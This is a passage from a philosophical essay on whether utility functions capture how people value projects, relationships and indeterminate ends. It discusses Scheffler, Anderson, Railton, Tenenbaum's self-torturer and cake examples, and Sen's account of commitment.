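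Projects can also still give people reasons after they end badly. If Beth has to stop writing because she needs to earn money, she has reason to be sad, to hope to return to it and perhaps to keep taking notes. If she loses interest, she may have reason to try to recover it. But Betzler thinks that if Beth turns out not to have enough talent, novel-writing was never her project, because she was unable to respond properly to the reasons it involved. This is hard to accept, even though Betzler allows for intermediate cases, because many people have spent decades writing bad novels, and their lives look very much like those of people with projects.

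Samuel Scheffler, whose work Betzler draws on, takes a different view of how much these reasons demand. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons* (2004), he argues that valuing a project or a relationship for its own sake is partly a matter of seeing oneself as having reasons that depend on it. Friends are vulnerable to each other and can expect certain things of each other, so somebody who ignores a friend's needs wrongs the friend. A novel can't expect anything of its writer, and although the reasons that come from a project may be the strongest a person has, on Scheffler's view the person is merely entitled to act on them. He later added that someone who finishes one project and quickly starts another needn't be insensitive to the value of the first, whereas we would have doubts about someone who replaced a dead friend so quickly.

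Betzler agrees that Beth wouldn't wrong anybody by forgetting about her novel, but thinks we could still fairly criticise her. Responding to a project after it ends is part of valuing it, so if Beth feels nothing, we may wonder whether she ever valued it. Learning to value something worthwhile is also an achievement that gives life meaning, and Beth can't be sure of managing it again. The longer she writes, the more she also comes to see herself as a novelist, and if she simply drops writing, she loses part of how she knows what matters to her.

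The first of these points is weaker than it looks, because if Beth's indifference shows that she never had a project, she is not ignoring any reasons that came from one. The points about meaning and identity give her some reason to hesitate, though a promising new project could outweigh it. The disagreement may also have narrowed, since Betzler reports that Scheffler's 2025 book describes projects as making demands on people with something like practical necessity.

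This dispute is hard even to state in terms of utility functions. When Beth stops preferring to write, one function fits her choices before the change and another fits her choices after it equally well, but nothing in either makes the change a lapse.

### Valuing, and different ways of doing it

Scheffler's broader account of valuing explains why projects involve emotions as well as choices. On this account, people who value something for its own sake believe that it is good or worthwhile. Their emotions depend on how it fares, and they regard those emotions as appropriate. They are also disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action when those facts are relevant to a decision.

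A preference needn't involve any of this. Someone can prefer aisle seats to window seats without thinking they are worthwhile or feeling much about them. Valuing something is also more than believing it is valuable. Most people think many things are worth devoting a life to but feel drawn to only a few of them. Some philosophers deny that valuing something requires believing it is valuable. A man might treasure an old pop song that he thinks is rubbish. But even he has feelings about the song, which a mere preference doesn't involve.

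Seeing something as a reason also involves more than giving it weight. Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, describes a woman who is committed to being a good enough daughter. When her mother falls ill, the daughter sees the illness as a reason to make sure her mother gets good care, and also as requiring some real effort from her. By contrast, a mother can see her son's wish for a new bike as a reason to buy him one without feeling obliged to. The daughter's ideal explains why she sees the illness this way, but she doesn't usually think about the ideal when she decides what to do, so a complete list of the considerations she weighed, with their weights, would leave it out.

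Elizabeth Anderson argued in her 1993 book *Value in Ethics and Economics* that things differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. We love some things, respect or admire others, and merely use others, and each way of valuing has its own standards for feeling, thinking and acting. We can swap a thing we merely use for anything that works as well, but loving a child rules out such a swap. In *Making Sense of Value*, a review of Anderson's book, Piper (1996) notes that loving parents are proud when their children achieve something, alarmed when they are in danger and disposed to rescue them. We wouldn't say that parents valued their children if they felt the pride but were indifferent to the danger. Respect calls for different conduct, such as letting adults make their own mistakes. The fitting attitude can also depend on history. In one of Anderson's examples, a woman has good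 reason to cherish an ugly bracelet from a friend, but it would make sense for her to stop if the two became enemies, even though the bracelet would be no uglier.

Anderson concludes that most states of affairs are worth caring about only because of the people, animals, communities and things in them. Parents want their sick child to recover, for example, because they love the child. If this is right, a theory shouldn't start from a ranking of outcomes, because people usually rank outcomes according to whom and what they already care about.

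Piper is sympathetic to much of this but objects to another of Anderson's claims, that people value something in a particular way only if they express it in conduct that meets shared social norms. Piper describes a television advertisement in which a man takes a woman to dinner by candlelight and gives her what looks like a ring box but contains a ceramic pin with the face of a clown. He may have expressed his feelings badly, but that doesn't show he has none. People could hardly invent new ways of showing affection if the affection depended on existing norms, and Anderson herself allows that a society can lack the norms its members need. Piper seems to be right. The objection doesn't undermine Anderson's view that there are different ways of valuing, but it means that observers can't always identify them from what people do.

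### Promoting a value and honouring it

The distinction between promoting a value and honouring it has been particularly important in moral philosophy. People promote a value by bringing about as much of it as possible, by whatever means, and honour it by acting in keeping with it themselves. Pettit (2000) describes non-consequentialists as telling people to follow certain patterns in their own lives, for example by nurturing their friendships or respecting the rights of their dependants. Someone who only wanted to promote friendship might neglect a friend to run a club where hundreds of others would make friends.

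In George's case, promoting a value and honouring it require different choices. On the figures above, weapons research does less harm if he takes the job (−6) than if he refuses it (−10). If opposing weapons research meant promoting a world with less of it, George should accept, and might even think himself lucky to get the chance. He refuses because he wants no part in the research. This doesn't necessarily make him more sincere than a chemist who took the job to slow the research down, and some people would admire that chemist more.

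A consequentializer can say that George is promoting his own non-participation. But suppose that doing one week of weapons research now would ensure that he never had to do any again, and that otherwise he would end up doing a year of it. Someone who wanted to minimise his own participation would do the week, but George might well refuse. As with the strict rule against lying, a utility function can fit his refusal by giving extra weight to what he does now, though he needn't think that this week matters more than the others.

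### What a ranking contains

The argument that a ranking of outcomes leaves these attitudes out has four premises:

1. To value something is to have a set of beliefs, emotional dispositions and dispositions to see reasons, all directed at that thing.
2. This set differs between love, respect and use, and between promoting a value and honouring it.
3. These states help to produce the agent's choices.
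4. A ranking of outcomes, even with numbers attached, contains only comparisons between outcomes, and agents who value things in different ways can make the same comparisons.

If all four claims are true, we can't tell from a ranking how an agent values anything, so the ranking leaves out part of what produces the agent's choices.

A defender of utility functions is most likely to dispute the fourth premise. The honest customer and the gangster who pays for his coffee because of the camera don't support it, since they would choose differently if the camera broke, and so their complete rankings differ. A marriage in which affection has lapsed for a time is a better example. Railton thinks the spouses should then act as they would have out of love. A husband who did this perfectly, out of duty, could rank every option exactly as a loving husband would.

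A defender of utility functions could include feelings in the outcomes, so that the loving husband's outcomes contain love and the dutiful husband's don't. That would distinguish the two men, but it wouldn't turn love into a preference. A ranking that favors outcomes with love represents somebody who wants to love his wife, and the dutiful husband may strongly want that without loving her.

### A project as a goal with a large weight

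A simpler reply to the argument is that a project is just a goal that matters a great deal. But if George's goal is a world with less weapons research, the more he cares about it, the stronger the case for taking the job. Doubling the goal's weight changes the value of taking the job from −6 to −12 and the value of refusing it from −10 to −20. To explain his refusal, the weight has to go on his own participation instead. With the penalty of 8 that fitted his refusal earlier, he turns down a salary worth 3 to his family but would accept one worth 5, since taking the job would then come to −9, compared with −10 for refusing.

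George might be insulted by this forecast, but it could be true, and it wouldn't show that his commitment was fake. Railton points out that people can be committed to both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, although at most one of the commitments can win when they conflict. Something is an end in itself when it gives reasons directly, rather than by serving some further aim, and such reasons can be weak or strong. A club chess player who happily misses a tournament for a cousin's wedding still has a project, while a smoker desperate for a cigarette has a much stronger desire but no project. So defenders of projects shouldn't claim that projects have infinite weight, and their opponents can't turn a goal into a project by giving it more weight.

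Weights also have little to do with which emotions are appropriate. Suppose that Beth's novel never appears, either because her publisher goes bankrupt or because she couldn't be bothered to revise it. A utility function could assign the same number to both outcomes, or different ones. Either way, the numbers wouldn't show that she would be disappointed by the bankruptcy and ashamed of her laziness. For some purposes this doesn't matter. The older chemist only wants to know what salary George would accept, so he doesn't need an account of shame.

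### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

Railton offers consequentialists a subtler reply, which lets an agent have all of these attitudes. He begins with the example of John, who takes excellent care of his wife, Anne. When a friend remarks on this, John says that people should help each other when they are well placed to, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else, and that life would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love. All of this is true, and he has real affection for her. But Anne might be hurt to hear it, because she and their marriage seem to matter to him mainly as an opportunity to do good.

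Railton thinks that consequentialists don't have to be like John. A tennis player who is obsessed with winning may play better once he learns to get absorbed in the game. He would give up this approach if it didn't work, but he does come to enjoy tennis for its own sake. Similarly, someone can accept what Railton calls objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, without trying to work out the best results before every act, as subjective consequentialism would require. Railton's example of such a sophisticated consequentialist is Juan. When a friend asks about his devotion to his wife, Linda, Juan says that he loves her and that doing things for her means a lot to him. Only when the friend brings up needier people does he add that the world is better if people can have relationships like theirs. Juan doesn't care for Linda in order to improve the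 world, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible.

In Railton's example, Juan sometimes knowingly does less good than he could. He and Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip, although he could have given the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton considers the trip the wrong act by consequentialist standards, even counting Linda's unhappiness and Juan's guilt if he stayed home. Still, Juan may have the right character. If he were the sort of person who would donate the fare instead, he would be less devoted to Linda, and might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life.

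A function that counted only the overall good would therefore misrepresent Juan's trip, while one that gave Linda extra weight could represent it correctly. His concern for the overall good helps to explain why he keeps the character he has, but love explains the trip. In a more extreme case, Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people don't follow a Kantian morality. Sophisticated consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Afterwards they would have the best characters available by consequentialist standards, but none of them would be aiming at the best outcome.

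Cocking and Oakley (1995) object to the condition under which someone like Juan would change course, as well as to what motivates him, because such conditions help determine what sort of relationship two people have. If a man is warm towards a colleague only while she is useful to him, she is a business contact, even if his warmth is real. Railton's partial answer is that all commitments depend on something, since friends move away and projects turn out to be dull, and that a commitment can be contingent without being expendable. But it probably matters what the commitment depends on. Linda might be glad to have a husband who would reconsider the marriage if it involved him in something terrible, but dismayed to have one who would reconsider it if he could raise more for Oxfam as a single man.

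Some consequentialists try to avoid Railton's split between the standard and the motive. *The Alienation Objection*, a page on utilitarianism.net, describes a "subsumption strategy" in which a utilitarian's motivation can include direct concern for particular people, so that caring about everyone's good includes caring about Anne as an individual. Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, attributes the conflict with ordinary moral psychology to utilitarian theories of value, and thinks that consequentialists with a different theory of value can avoid it. These proposals may make consequentialism easier to live by, but they do so by giving the agent richer attitudes, which are still something more than the ranking.

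A utility function can fit the choices of George, Beth and Juan, provided that its outcomes include what George himself does and whom Juan goes to see. Predicting new choices is harder. An observer could fix a function that forecasts many of George's later decisions, but only by already knowing that he honours his opposition to chemical weapons and doesn't merely promote it, and the forecasts will fail if he loses his convictions. The function falls short as an explanation, because all three compare outcomes as they do on account of what they value and how they value it. If an agent had no such attitudes and really did compare outcomes and pick the best, the function could also explain its choices.

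## Ends that are spread over time and left partly open

When Beth began her novel, she presumably hadn't settled exactly how good or how long it had to be, or when she had to finish it. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum thinks nearly all human ends are like this, including modest ones such as making dinner. He calls them indeterminate ends because they leave partly open what counts as achieving them. In his view, decision theory misdescribes how people pursue such ends, even when love, pride and shame aren't involved.

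In *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, Haase (2023) lists three ways an end, such as writing a novel, can be open. Its content may be vague, since nobody can say exactly how short a novel can get before it is a novella. The writer may not have thought to exclude some unacceptable versions, such as a novel that libels her brother. She may also not have decided how good the novel has to be. She settles these matters as she goes.

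### Starting from actions

In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum (2023) summarises what he calls the Extended Theory of Rationality, a theory of instrumental rationality. It concerns how coherently and efficiently people pursue their ends, not whether those ends are worth pursuing. For example, if he is intent on putting up a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in his back yard, that may be stupid, but the theory only covers how he goes about it.

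Any such theory needs attitudes to start from, a result to end with, and principles that connect them. Decision theory starts from preferences, ends with a choice, and connects them by the principle of maximising expected utility. In the Extended Theory, intentional actions are both the starting point and the result, as when I am making the batter because I am making a cake. Its single principle is that a rational agent who is pursuing an end takes means that are together sufficient for it. It follows that a rational agent doesn't pursue incompatible ends, because nobody can take sufficient means to both. Someone who wants to sing as much as possible and to be as good a marathon runner as possible will discover that she can't do both at once. She must then give up or modify at least one of these ends, but she may choose which, and she needn't favour the one she desires more strongly.

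Tenenbaum has several complaints about starting from preferences. Preferences compare things, and many ends don't settle the comparisons. He wants to read novels and to do his job properly, but these ends don't determine whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly better work. Decision theory leaves people free to want anything, even to prefer the destruction of the university to scratching a finger, so he thinks it should also leave them free to pursue ends with blurred edges. He objects too that the theory stops at the choice. Suppose Mary rightly chooses an apple over a pear, but climbs an electric fence to get it and predictably loses her sense of taste. Her choice was fine and her action was irrational. (A decision theorist would probably reply that climbing the fence was itself one of her options, and a bad one.)

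Tenenbaum's other example is a subway ride to work in which he spaces out until his stop. At any moment he could instead grade a paper, read a book, play a game on his phone or move to a slightly better seat. If the ideal is to maximise utility at every moment, he falls short whenever one of these would be better, and a defender of the ideal has to excuse him on the grounds that human minds are limited. Tenenbaum thinks he needs no excuse, since he rode the subway to get to work and got there. A utility function could match the ride by giving a high value to spacing out, but the ride seems rational even if he didn't enjoy it that much.

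Preferences still have a place in the theory, but they come from ends. Someone building a house has reason to prefer bricks to straw. If one of two hikes is better for every purpose the hiker has, and nothing else is at stake, she should take it. A father leaves an important football match when his child is in distress because putting the child first is a further end of his. Money and health help with almost any end, and it is usually clear what counts as more of them, so decision theory is most convincing in matters like investment. Tenenbaum expects exceptions even there. He thinks someone who is certain to get a million dollars can make money, while someone with a gamble can only try to make it, so people with the Allais preferences may be rational.

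### The cake and the radio

Tenenbaum's central example is baking a cake with the radio on. Baking has gaps in it: he turns on the oven, whips the eggs, listens to the radio for a while and then measures the flour. The radio does nothing for the cake, but the cake limits what he can do in the gaps, so he will turn down a friend who wants help with moving house. It also limits how long he can listen, because the whipped eggs will eventually turn to mush. Four things are true of him:

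1. One more moment of radio never makes the difference between an acceptable cake and an unacceptable one.
2. At every moment he would rather listen for one more moment than go back to baking.
3. If he always does what he would rather do, there will be no cake.
4. He would rather have a cake and less radio than no cake.

Suppose rationality required the baker to take the option he most prefers at every moment. He would then have to keep listening to the radio, and nobody who liked the radio could rationally bake a cake. So he must have permission to go back to baking even though he would rather listen. Permission is not enough, because if he never used it he would still end up without a cake. Rationality must therefore require him to use it some of the time. But it can't require him to use it at any particular moment, since he could always have waited one moment more. So he could listen all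 afternoon without being irrational at any single moment, and still be irrational over the afternoon as a whole. Tenenbaum calls this the nonsupervenience thesis: whether someone is rational at each moment doesn't determine whether he is rational over the whole interval.

By the same argument, satisficing, or settling for a good enough option, can be the ideal, though people usually defend it as a shortcut for those who lack the time or brainpower to find the best option. If he could always have listened for a millisecond longer without harming the cake, there is no best combination of cake and radio, and even unlimited brainpower wouldn't help him find one. Unlike the version that Brown considered, this kind of satisficing doesn't measure options against the best alternative, because there isn't one. It also doesn't justify making a bad cake. If he can use better flour without spending more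 money or time, or missing any of the radio, he should.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a clear case of this kind. A woman wears a device that runs an electric current through her body, and she can never take it off. A dial sets the current from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting, but never down, and each turn earns her $10,000. She can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so she seems to have good reason to turn the dial every week. At the top she would have $10 million but be in agony, and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

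She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences are circular, so no utility function over the settings can represent them. It seems ordinary to want a large sum for an imperceptible change and to refuse any sum for a lifetime of agony, though orthodox decision theorists can call her irrational.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, raise the payment to $100,000 and allow the differences in pain to be just perceptible. They attribute two indeterminate ends to the self-torturer, living relatively free of pain and making enough money. The first end permits her to refuse an offer even though she prefers to accept it, but if she refused every offer, she would not make enough money. She is rational if she stops at any setting that is acceptable for both ends, and she does not have to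 stop at any particular one.

Someone who means to buy milk on the way home and passes seven grocery stores can skip any of the first six, but if he skips them all, he must stop at the seventh. The self-torturer never reaches a setting at which she must stop. She has to stop before it is too late, but wherever she stops, stopping one setting later would have done just as well.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also think that a solution should treat one-off offers differently from repeated ones. Suppose Barry's chronic back pain is exactly as bad as the pain at the dial setting where he would have stopped. Trustworthy scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept, and perhaps he should. Their account permits this because one injection doesn't threaten his end of living relatively free of pain. A utility function over amounts of pain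 and money can't treat the two cases differently, so if the next step up is a mistake for someone turning the dial, it is also a mistake for Barry.

### A best stopping point that nobody can identify

One reply is that there is a best place to stop, but we don't know where it is. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares these cases to the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap seems always to leave a heap, but if that were true, we could remove grains one at a time until only five were left and still have a heap. On most theories of vagueness, the principle fails somewhere, although where it fails is unknowable or indeterminate.

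Elson's example is a shepherd who gets 200 units of utility from building a cairn, which takes exactly fifteen stones. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and he loses 4 units by missing television during that time. With ten hours until dark, he should watch television for two and a half hours and then work without a break, which gives him 200 − 60 = 140 units. Waiting is better only until those two and a half hours are up. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague when he should start, but he would still be wrong to think that waiting is always better.

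If Elson is right, the first claim about the radio is false at some moment, and the second is then doubtful too. Someone who doesn't know when the eggs will turn to mush should treat each extra minute as a small risk to the cake, and at some point the risk will outweigh the pleasure of listening.

Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a case in which no such stage arrives. In their example, each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, however many the smoker has smoked before. Smoking twenty a day for thirty years then carries a risk of about 89%, though no single cigarette adds much. If every cigarette is equally pleasant, a smoker with stable preferences faces the same trade-off each time, so a maximiser must smoke either all of them or none. Yet it doesn't seem irrational to smoke a few and quit. This example avoids the paradox of the heap, but it depends on the pleasure staying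 constant. If later cigarettes are less enjoyable, a maximiser can smoke some and then stop.

Elson gives an illustrative utility function for the self-torturer. Each payment is worth 5, and the disutility of the pain at setting k is about 1.333 to the power of k. The tenth turn of the dial adds 4.4 in pain and the eleventh adds 5.9, so she should stop at 10. If her preferences are vague, the peak becomes a range of settings, and she should stop somewhere within it. This is close to what Tenenbaum and Raffman recommend, but it doesn't require permitting her to act against her preferences. *Do we have Vague Projects?*, a 2016 blog post, makes the related objection that our interest in avoiding pain is graded and not vague, and that it would be strange to aim at some vague level of sufficiency when writing a book.

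Barry is a problem for this reply, because on Elson's numbers he must refuse the injection if his back hurts as much as setting 10. The intuition that he should accept depends partly on wealth, since the self-torturer may already be rich by then and Barry may not be. Tenenbaum therefore stipulates in a blog post, *Rational Powers in Action III*, that they are equally wealthy. Intuitions still clash over whether $100,000 could ever be too little to make up for a barely noticeable pain felt for life. If the difference in pain is truly imperceptible, Elson concedes that refusing the money is hard to justify, and that this is a problem for every view. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy try to solve it by having the self-torturer describe the settings many times in random order. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time, which would be evidence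 that the second hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now.

Elson shows that the puzzle can't prove that people with indeterminate ends lack a utility function. But the function in the example assumes a rate of exchange between pain and money, and Tenenbaum claims that people can be fully rational without such a rate.

### Whole courses of action and looser preferences

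The self-torturer's preferences would probably still be circular if she compared whole courses of action (stopping at 0, stopping at 1, and so on) instead of deciding about one turn at a time. If she prefers being at 26 to being at 25, she presumably also prefers the course that ends at 26 to the one that ends at 25. She would never pick setting 1,000 from the full list, but it doesn't follow that there is one setting she prefers to all the others.

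She could instead pick a setting, say 25, and stick to it. White (2017) describes this as the most common approach to the puzzle, but finds both it and Tenenbaum and Raffman's account incomplete. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that if she goes on to 26 and stops there, she has more money and an acceptable amount of pain, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. Michael Bratman, who thinks plans have rational authority of their own, answers that once she abandons her plan she can expect to continue to the highest setting. That gives people who can't trust themselves a good reason to keep to the plan, but a rational person could apparently just stop. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants that advancing may satisfy her preferences better every time, but argues that it can still fail to be what she ought to do. If so, what she ought to do isn't simply whatever ranks highest.

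Imprecise preferences do better. Suppose she can't say whether a payment is worth 3, 8 or something in between. On Elson's pain curve, she should stop at setting 8 if the payment is worth 3 and at setting 12 if it is worth 8, so she can defensibly stop anywhere from 8 to 12, much as Tenenbaum wants. This doesn't help Barry, who must still refuse at 12, and the range still has sharp boundaries. Tenenbaum objects that theories with gaps or imprecision still start from the wrong attitudes, but this matters little to somebody who only wants to know roughly when she will stop.

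An observer can fit a utility function to a woman who stops at 25 by giving that outcome the highest number. To fit her one-off choices too, the function must distinguish turns that belong to a series from turns that don't, as the polite guest's function distinguished the last apple from the others. Neither the function nor Tenenbaum's theory can predict that she will stop at exactly 25, and his theory implies only that a rational person will stop somewhere acceptable. But his theory seems to explain her choice better. She stopped because she had enough money and didn't want much pain, and she needn't have thought that 25 was better than 24 or 26.

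### Doing enough

Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, suggests that a requirement to do enough of something, but at no particular time, may be too weak to guide anyone. He imagines wanting to read *War and Peace* on holiday but always preferring to swim. Whenever he wonders whether to read another chapter, a theory with only this requirement allows him to do either. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, replies that "often enough" is all the guidance there is. A nervous skydiver at the open door of a plane has to jump soon, but no theory could specify the exact moment. People who need more guidance can adopt a stricter policy, such as reading ten pages before breakfast.

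Mayr also describes a writer who wastes the early part of his project watching football, then adopts a schedule and finishes a decent book. Tenenbaum holds that this writer was never irrational about the book, because his own competent efforts produced it. Mayr objects that a principle can't guide someone who can only find out afterwards whether he complied with it. Mayr's view is more natural, since the writer couldn't count on reforming. Tenenbaum accepts that people who expect to keep procrastinating must change their methods, because otherwise they aren't taking sufficient means to their end. But he admits that predicting one's own future conduct as one would predict rain can seem like cheating.

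Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, shares much of Tenenbaum's outlook but doubts that anyone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A would-be author who is watching television may already be frittering away his life. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away a life is like killing someone, because a person was doing it only if it eventually got done. If the would-be author reforms, he was only watching television. Andreou can accept this and still hold that would-be authors who never reform were irrational at particular moments. Both agree that the longer pattern explains what was wrong.

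Andreou's objection to "good enough" is more damaging. If setting 0 is satisfactory and setting 20 would be great, a self-torturer who stays at 0 seems foolish. Andreou proposes that when no option is best, people should choose from the highest category available, even if that is only "bad" when the alternative is "terrible". Tenenbaum applies such categories to each end separately, so the self-torturer might aim for a significant amount of money and only a little pain. He doubts that there could be any basis for an overall category. Andreou's rule matches how people talk about their lives, but it brings back a coarse overall ranking of outcomes, which is part of what Tenenbaum wanted to avoid.

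Uncertainty also causes trouble for the theory, which tells people to take sufficient means when they often don't know of any. Tenenbaum answers that someone who doesn't know whether she can do something can only try to do it, and that trying is a different action with its own sufficient means. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, replies that people who are really trying hold themselves to the standards of success. A runner avoids staying out all night before a marathon because she might then fail to finish, not because she would fail to try. Tenenbaum responds that the principle can't simply become "take the means most likely to work", since those might wreck a person's other ends. He adds that some tries are better than others, and that means more likely to succeed make for a better try.

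Paul also worries about how people revise their ends. Somebody with too many commitments can lower her standards until they all fit, and then do everything badly. A coward can drop each end as soon as it becomes dangerous, and so never fail to take the means to an end he still has. Tenenbaum calls cowardice a vice that limits what a person can pursue but doesn't make any particular action irrational. He compares it to his own odd way of holding a pen, which rules out fountain pens but doesn't spoil his writing with other pens. Paul points out that, if this is right, some of what makes a person instrumentally rational lies in her dispositions and not in her actions.

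Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, argues that a theory that starts from actions misses some cases of irrationality. A swimmer decides to race tomorrow and knows she must register, but doesn't intend to register and does nothing else about the race. She seems irrational, yet she has taken no action for the theory to start from. Tenenbaum says that if she has even turned down a party because of the race, she has already begun to pursue it. If she has done nothing at all, he suspects that the conflict is between her beliefs about what she will do. Brunero would rather let the theory start from intentions as well as actions, which seems a small concession.

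Brunero's other example is Patty, who chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. The only method she knows will work is blackmail, which she refuses to use on principle, so she lobbies committees instead. She isn't irrational, even though she fails to take sufficient means to her end. Tenenbaum can say that her end is now to try to get a hire, and that lobbying is sufficient for that. But suppose the only sure method is to collect some paperwork from the mathematics building, and she refuses because she has a phobia of the building. The same reply would count her as rational here too, and Brunero thinks it shouldn't. Tenenbaum accepts that her refusal may be instrumentally rational if the phobia makes the visit so unpleasant that she adopts the end of avoiding the building. He has misgivings about the case where she refuses against her own better judgement.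 The blackmail and paperwork cases differ in her reason for refusing, and a theory about the efficient pursuit of ends doesn't cover whether a principle is a better reason than a phobia.

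## Norms, promises and plans that bind an agent

Patty won't blackmail the dean, even though blackmail would get her department its logician, and her refusal may serve no other aim of hers. She has a normative commitment, which is a norm, promise or plan that an agent treats as binding even when breaking it would serve the agent's other aims. Amartya Sen has argued since the 1970s that the standard economic account of choice cannot accommodate commitments like hers. That account treats people as self-interested, an idea that Sen separated into three assumptions.

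### Sen's three assumptions

Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, sets them out roughly as follows:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: she chooses whatever best achieves her own goals, irrespective of other people's.

Sen's best-known example concerns torture. If hearing about the torture of strangers makes a woman feel sick, her welfare depends on more than her own consumption, so the first assumption is false of her. She may still campaign against torture purely to feel better, which is consistent with the other two. Another woman isn't upset by hearing about torture but thinks it wrong and gives up her weekends to help stop it. She violates the second assumption, because she has a goal besides her own welfare. But the goal is hers, so the third may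 still be true of her.

An agent breaks the third assumption when she holds back from pursuing even her own goals. Suppose a committee chair wants her proposal to pass and could make sure it does by calling the vote after its opponents have left. She calls it while they are still there, because waiting until they left would be unfair to them. On Sen's view, she need not have replaced her goal with another one. She can want the proposal to pass as much as before and still not do everything she could to get it passed.

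Sen calls the first campaigner's motive sympathy, meaning that other people's situation affects her own welfare. The second campaigner and the chair act from commitment, which breaks the link between a person's welfare and her choices. Commitment needn't be admirable, and Cudd notes that loyalty to a bad cause can involve it. Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009) credits the economist Gary Becker with making room for sympathy, since his theory lets other people's welfare enter a person's utility function. But Becker uses the same function for what she maximises and for how well off she is, so his theory can't describe someone who helps others when doing so leaves her worse off overall.

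Sen's 1977 paper *Rational Fools* uses a story to show why the difference matters. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second asks which one the first would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second then asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he liked to see his friend enjoy the large one, he would have nothing to complain about. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of good manners while wanting the large one. An observer who saw him take the small apple might infer that he preferred small apples. That preference would fit his choice, but the observer would misjudge how he would feel about being left with the small one.

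### Setting one's own goals aside

Philosophers have resisted dropping self-goal choice much more than the other two assumptions. Philip Pettit, one of the main critics, distinguishes two kinds of commitment. In goal-modifying commitment, people change their goals in response to other people's. The second campaigner might be an example, if she took up the cause after meeting some of the victims. In goal-displacing commitment, people set their own goals aside and act on those of another person or a group. Only the second kind conflicts with self-goal choice.

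Sen's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, once and without consulting the other, whether to cooperate. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player scores 0 and the other scores 5. Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by not cooperating (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who pursue only their own scores end up with 1 each. Yet people often cooperate in such experiments. They may care about each other's scores, in which case their own scores don't fully measure what they want and they were never in the dilemma. Sen's explanation is instead that each player wants the highest score for herself but acts as if she most wanted both to cooperate, because she thinks of herself as part of a group.

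Cudd suggests that this is rational because the players do better by their own preferences than if they had acted on those preferences directly. That is true of the pair, who get 3 each instead of 1, but not of either player alone, who could have had 5.

Pettit's objection is that nobody could act in the way Sen describes. It can be set out in four steps:

1. To act intentionally is to pursue a goal.
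2. A goal can guide someone's action only if she has adopted it, which makes it her own.
3. So everyone who acts intentionally is pursuing a goal of her own.
4. Goal-displacing commitment would be intentional action on a goal that is not the agent's own, so there is no such thing.

An example in Schmid's *Beyond Self-Goal Choice* (2009) supports the second step. If I intend to close a door and a draught shuts it first, I may get the closed door I wanted, but I haven't done what I intended. I can try to get you to close it, but I can't intend your action in the way I intend my own. So even someone who devotes her life to another person's aims has to make them her own before she can act on them.

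Pettit also explains why Sen disagrees. As Peter and Schmid (2005) report in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Pettit believes that Sen and the economists he criticises share a mistaken interpretation of rational choice theory, and that distinguishing "phenomenal" desires from "non-phenomenal" ones corrects it. Phenomenal desires are those people feel, such as thirst. If only these counted, a player who longs for 5 points and cooperates anyway would seem to be acting against everything she wants. But a person can also be disposed to do her part without feeling any urge to do it, and if that disposition counts as a desire, she still has a goal.

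Daniel Hausman defends the standard theory in a similar way, proposing that economists use "preference" only for a ranking that takes everything into account, and treat commitments as one of the things that shape it. The chair then simply prefers a fair vote that she may lose to an unfair one that she will win. This rule is useful for forecasting her behaviour, but the preference records the conclusion she reached without explaining it. Schmid points out that people distinguish between doing something because they want to and wanting to do it because they think they have a reason. John Searle gives the example of a man who has ordered a beer and so has a reason to pay for it, whether or not he wants to. Searle adds that recognising this reason produces a "secondary desire" to pay. Schmid calls such desires too good to be true, since people often recognise a reason to do something and still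 don't do it.

Pauer-Studer (2006), in *Identity, Commitment, and Morality*, defends Sen by making the idea of adopting another person's goal less strange. Someone who enjoys being lazy and eating sweets may give that up and adopt a friend's goal of jogging every day. She comes to see good reasons for jogging herself, rather than taking over her friend's jogging, and Pauer-Studer thinks that adopting another person's goal never means more than this. The account is sensible, but Pettit could accept all of it, because jogging becomes the woman's own goal once she endorses it. Pauer-Studer agrees that this is still self-goal choice.

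Cudd looks for goal-displacing commitment in norms that people follow without thinking about them. Anil picks the mango because he habitually cooks the food of his homeland. If he had picked it to impress his girlfriend, he would have been pursuing a goal. Cudd counts the habit as agency too, because it is governed by a norm Anil has absorbed, and so rejects Pettit's first step. That may be right about much of everyday life, but it doesn't help explain Patty or the chair, who know exactly what they are giving up.

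### Shared goals and rules of conduct

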